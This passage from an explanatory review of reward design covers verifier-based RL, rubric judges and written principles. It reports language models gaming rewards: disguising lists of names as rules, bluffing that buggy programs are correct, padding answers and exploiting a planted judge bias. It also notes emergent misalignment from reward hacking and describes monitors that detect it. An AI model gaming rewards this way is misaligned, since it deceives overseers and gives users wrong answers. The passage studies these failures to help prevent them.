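| Eight models without verifiable rewards | 0 |

Most of these answers were to the harder puzzles. GPT-5 nano found a real rule for only 3% of the hardest ones, so it may have listed names because it couldn't find a rule. Some answers looked more deceptive because the list was written in the form of a rule.

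Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with verifiable rewards. The table gives this only moderate support, because two such models never showed the behaviour, and OpenAI's models are only presumed to have been trained this way, since the company hasn't published their training. OLMo is more informative because its training is public. OLMo-3 32B never listed names, while OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training, did so 13 times.

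The best evidence comes from an experiment with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one trained with the simple verifier and the other with the verifier that renames the trains. For about 250 updates, the first copy did equally well on the simple verifier and on renamed trains. Its reward from the simple verifier then kept rising while its score on renamed trains levelled off, and after 500 updates the two were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy showed almost no gap. Each verifier was tested in one run, on one type of puzzle, but the difference between the copies was large.

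### Why the reward can't reveal the problem

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when reward can rise while correctness falls. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are really wrong. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, which they assume, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 60% to 80% during training while q rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has gone up by a third, but correct answers have fallen from 54% to 48%. For small changes, this happens whenever

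p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p).

Moya and colleagues also prove that a developer can't discover this from the training record, however detailed it is. The record contains the prompts, the answers and the verifier's marks, all of which would be the same if every accepted answer were right. So no method that uses only the record is guaranteed to reduce wrong answers without also reducing right ones.

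The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed from the training record alone, and a developer usually has more information than the marks. Anyone who reads a list of train names can see that it isn't a rule, but that knowledge comes from outside the record. Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for real correctness and using the results to correct the updates. In their experiment with a language model, correctness was falling while the reward rose, and partial auditing reversed the fall.

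A developer can also audit the verifier before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did so on a task where they could calculate the true reward exactly. A model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the facts that settled the decision and no others. The policy has only 124,416 possible inputs, so a computer can work out every correct explanation. The researchers measured how often each flawed verifier preferred the worse of two explanations, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on that verifier's rewards. The model's true score before this training was 0.731.

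| What the verifier rewarded | Preferred the worse explanation | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact explanation | 0% | 0.871 |
| Facts sufficient to settle the decision | 21% | 0.667 |
| The right decision, with any explanation | 50% | 0.714 |

The verifier in the second row doesn't detect irrelevant facts, so the model learned to cite about eight facts where three were enough. Its reward reached 0.94 while its true score fell. With the verifier in the third row, every attempt soon received the maximum reward, and in 137 of 150 updates the model had nothing to learn from.

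Random noise did less damage for its size than errors in the model's favour, because it weakened the training signal without giving the model anything to exploit. The size of the damage varied a lot between repeat experiments, but its direction was the same in all ten. In a related task, described in *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), even an exact verifier didn't improve accuracy on new cases. That training lasted only 25 updates, but the result illustrates that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a model will learn.

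### Effects beyond the task

A model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly, according to Zhang's summary of *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which researchers at Anthropic published in November 2025. Cheating a verifier may therefore do harm beyond bad code or a wasted training run.

The effect seems to depend on the type of hacking. Zhang suggests that it depends on whether the model's behaviour amounts to cheating, and writing an honest but faulty program doesn't. A list disguised as a rule is closer to cheating, but Helff and colleagues didn't test whether their models changed in other ways. Zhang also cites a 2026 study by Beigi and colleagues in which a correct reward reduced hacking to 3% of attempts, but the model was still able to hack. A low rate of hacking after a fix is therefore weak evidence that training has removed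 what the model learned.

### When guessing pays

A verifier can also encourage bad behaviour even when it grades every answer correctly. Most verifiers give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is better than admitting ignorance even if p is only 2%, so the model will learn to guess.

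The designer can change this by taking away 3 points for a wrong answer. Guessing then earns

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is above 75%. In general, a penalty of k points makes answering worthwhile above a confidence of k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. The reasoning is the same as for the hospital's treatment threshold, and the designer again has to decide how bad each mistake is. Paying 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer sets the same threshold of 75%.

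A single penalty reveals only whether the model's confidence is above the threshold. A user may want to know whether it is 76% or 99%, and for that the designer can have the model state its confidence q and score it with a proper loss. The two methods are closely related. For any threshold t, a reward of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one makes answering worthwhile when p is above t. Suppose that a model which states a confidence of q has to answer at every threshold below q. Adding up its expected rewards gives

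∫₀^q (p − t) dt = pq − q²/2,

which is highest at q = p. If p is 0.6, for example, stating 0.6 earns 0.18, while claiming certainty earns only 0.10. Apart from a constant and a factor of −½, this is the expected squared error between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which is a proper loss. A proper loss is thus equivalent to a whole range of guessing penalties applied at once.

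The calculation assumes that the model has an accurate estimate of its chance of success on each question and gives the response with the highest expected reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what training does in practice, using rewards that give b points for a response nobody checks and r points for one that passes a check. If the model's attempts at the second response pass with probability p, they earn pr points on average, so the model should keep making them during training when pr/b is above 1.

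In an experiment by Bottman and Oblomkov, a small model solved grade-school mathematics problems and could also earn a reward for saying "I don't know". It was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so a reward of 0.75 for "I don't know" and 1 for a right answer should lead it to stop trying. When the reward for "I don't know" was set too high, the model gave up on at least 80% of new problems, which must have included many it could have solved. Ideally, it would have given up only on the hard ones. Presumably, it learned to give up on hard problems and then did the same on easy ones.

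In another experiment, a model had to say whether a program was correct. It earned b for answering "correct", whether or not that was true, and r for answering "buggy" and giving an input that made the program fail. One of the models found such an input in 73.5% of its attempts, so r had to be more than 1.36 times b for reporting a bug to earn more on average than calling the buggy program correct.

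Across seven combinations of models and tasks, no run with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which Bottman and Oblomkov define as responding honestly in at most 20% of the relevant cases. Some runs with pr/b just above 1 nearly collapsed before recovering. Early in training, rewarding the model for calling correct programs "correct" also made it more likely to say the same of buggy ones.

Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 did not collapse into bluffing, because the model's attempts improved before bluffing took over. Bottman and Oblomkov showed this on logic puzzles by comparing the real check with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. At pr/b = 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs with the check, but collapsed in all four with the lottery. Both gave the same average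 reward at the start, but only the check gave more as the model improved.

A larger reward for honesty isn't always better. At pr/b = 3, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a high ratio and lowering it once the model's attempts have improved. In one of their logic tasks, this kept honesty at 67% or more at a ratio where, in training from scratch, it fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering. They used models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and deliberately added the unchecked reward, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to larger systems.

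## Written rubrics and principles applied by a language model

A program can check answers in competition mathematics by comparing them with the right number. Most medical questions have no such number, but a doctor can write a *rubric*, a list of what a good answer should contain. During training, a second language model, called the judge, reads each answer and decides which items on the list it contains. Those decisions determine the reward.

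The objective is both written and learned. Someone writes the criteria in ordinary words, but how the criteria apply in each case depends on the judge model, which learned to interpret them partly from human ratings.

### Scoring a medical answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) includes an example question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

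The table uses two invented answers and four of the seven criteria in the published rubric. Answer A recommends 150 units and explains why the first dose should be partial. Answer B works through the formula, notes that the condition is severe and recommends all 780 units.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
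| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidity is severe | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns, so A gets 1.7/3.0 = 0.57 and B gets 0.43. Training then makes answers like A more likely. If all four criteria had the same weight, both answers would get 0.5, and training would not favor the safe dose over the risky one. An answer that met all four criteria but also recommended a harmful drug would get full marks, because none of the criteria excludes harmful drugs.

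### Who wrote the rubrics, and how well they worked

Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had language models write the rubrics. GPT-4o wrote them for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about as many science questions. Both models worked from a reference answer to each question, which stood in for an expert. They labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers chose a number for each label.

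They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion and a program added up the weights, as in the table. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall, but with a single mark we can't see how the judge weighs the criteria.

The main baseline was a judge that scored answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on a multiple-choice science test. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the 31% may come from learning to write answers that this model scores highly. The 7% is more trustworthy because multiple-choice questions have right answers.

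In a separate experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and varied what the judge had to work with.

| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

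A model that was shown a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. When it wrote them without seeing one, its rubrics were only 0.3 points better than giving the judge the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues overstate this difference by calling it significant.

Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes an answer will contain.

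Rubrics can also supplement a checking program. The 2026 survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Another Scale AI group, which included Gunjal, studied the effects of heavy optimization against a rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained the same model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models, each from a different company and not used in training. On medical criteria, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 82.9% of the time and the strong judge 92.1%.

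Every 25 updates, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted answers that covered the right topic without making the exact claim. In the bicarbonate example, a judge might award the 0.7 points to an answer that recommends a partial dose without explaining why.

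A better judge can't correct for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the original model with the medical model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

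| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are correlations, and they haven't yet tested whether rubrics with more penalties would prevent the decline.

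The reversal may be less dramatic than it looks. The judges without a rubric still had written instructions to mark down answers that list many items and get several wrong, which is roughly what the trained model had learned to write. On HealthBench questions, its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The decline in factual correctness is still worrying in a medical assistant, and a doctor would probably give similar instructions.

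### Planting a bias in the judge

A judge may also prefer answers with features that no criterion mentions, such as confidence. These biases are hard to study because nobody knows in advance what they are. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the adjusted scores. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format, and the researchers tested each one in medicine and in general instruction-following.

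The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases, starting between updates 68 and 478. It did so sooner when good answers already tended to contain the rewarded feature. In medicine, training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, whereas training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1 even as the reward kept rising.

### What reduced the hacking

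The stronger judge helped most clearly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But it costs much more to run, which is one reason developers use weak judges.

They also found a way to tell when to stop training without consulting the panel. The model writes answers when given the rubric, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. This likelihood rises as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, it peaked within 100 updates of the panel's highest rubric score. But the panel applied the same rubric, so developers can't use this measure to detect a missing criterion.

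*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changed the reward by ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each update, so that the model couldn't rely on one trick to earn points every time. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training, and a stronger model checked the results. Late in training, the stronger judge gave the largest model an average score of 50.4% in science under the ordinary method and 57.4% when half the criteria were dropped.

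That is an improvement, but the ordinary run had peaked at 67.5% before it declined. Stopping that run near its peak would have helped more than dropping criteria and training for too long. A developer can both drop criteria and stop near the peak if she has an independent way to find it.

Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training records and looks for a change in the model's behavior. It found the hacking in all six runs, while simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed it in three. The agent doesn't repair anything, but *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubrics before training starts.

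### From human comparisons to written principles

Mahmoud and colleagues trace rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label thousands of them. The method used one short list of principles for all conversations, instead of a new rubric for each question.

In the method's first stage, the model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer in the light of a principle and rewrote it, and Anthropic trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a language model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle. Although the principles were written, the reward was still learned, by a reward model trained on the language model's choices about harm, which replaced human comparisons, and on human comparisons about helpfulness.

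In January 2026, Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic says it uses the document at several stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce training conversations and rank possible answers. The new text also gives reasons for its instructions, which leaves the model more room for interpretation than a checklist does. Anthropic hopes these reasons will help the model in situations that no rule anticipated.

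### Should preferences be the target at all?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that written principles are closer to the right target for alignment than people's preferences are. In their view, an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

Their argument starts from the observation that a contractor who compares two answers is usually judging how well each one follows the instructions, or how harmful it is, rather than which she would want for herself. Her choice is evidence about a standard, much as an examiner's marks are evidence about what counts as a good essay.

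They then argue that preferences make a poor target even when developers can measure them. Preferences change as people learn, and they adapt to whatever is available, including addictive things. If an assistant can influence what its user will want next year, "do what the user prefers" doesn't specify which preferences the assistant should serve. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a deployed model keeps serving the preferences people had when the developer collected the data.

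Adding up many people's preferences creates further problems. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers may measure their enjoyment well, but they don't show that the company should build the model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of insult, a majority vote will count it as harmless, so it may be better to ask the people it targets.

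Defenders of adding up preferences often cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility, that they share the same beliefs, and that society prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people often can't rank their own options on a single scale, let alone compare their scale with somebody else's. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, which was the difficulty with averaging 26 people's views on heart transplants.

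They accept learned rewards for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality and a learned reward can represent that tradeoff. They object to using one for an assistant that helps a person with everything for years.

The strongest reply is that someone still has to interpret an agreed standard and decide how much each part of it counts. Everyone might agree that a medical assistant should be "accurate, complete and concise" and still disagree about whether a frightened patient needs to hear about a rare side effect. Even with the detailed criteria in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, the weak judge disagreed with the panel about one medical criterion in six. The only way to find out whether people accept the standard in practice is to show them what it produces and ask, which means collecting ratings and comparisons again.

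Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept much of this, since they already treat ratings as evidence about standards. Under their approach, a developer would ask people "does this answer meet the standard for a medical assistant?" instead of "which do you like better?", and might give patients' answers more weight than contractors'. That seems a worthwhile change, but it reduces the role of preferences less than the paper's title implies. Negotiation also depends on preferences, because people bring their own to it, along with unequal power to insist on them.

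### Who gains influence when the criteria are public

When a developer infers its criteria from ratings, the raters have influence that outsiders can't see. The developer has even more influence, because it picks the raters and writes their instructions. If a patients' group dislikes how an assistant discusses pain relief, it has no written criterion to challenge.

If the developer publishes its criteria, the group can quote the line it wants changed, and so can a medical association, a regulator or a drug company's lobbyist. This gives more influence to people with the time and skill to argue about documents, and less to raters and to users who can recognise a good answer but will never read the criteria. The developer still decides what the criteria say unless it agrees to share that decision.

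Publication also makes mistakes easier to find. Gunjal and colleagues say they word pitfalls so that a good answer meets them and earns points. But one pitfall in the published bicarbonate rubric is reversed, because an answer meets it by *failing* to mention the risk of correcting the acidity too fast. The rubric's listed weight of −1 would penalize this omission, but the version of training that adds up weights gives every pitfall +0.9, so a judge that took the wording literally would reward it. One such error among seven criteria may do little harm, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that training on reversed rubrics cut a score from 23.4 to 2.9.

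Anyone who reads that rubric closely can spot the error, whereas a reward model trained on ratings could have learned the same error without anyone being able to point to it. But the rubric's text doesn't show how a judge will apply it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained two models on the same medical rubrics, and the one graded by the weak judge got much worse overall. An outsider who wants to hold a developer to its published criteria would also need to know which model applies them and how each is weighted.
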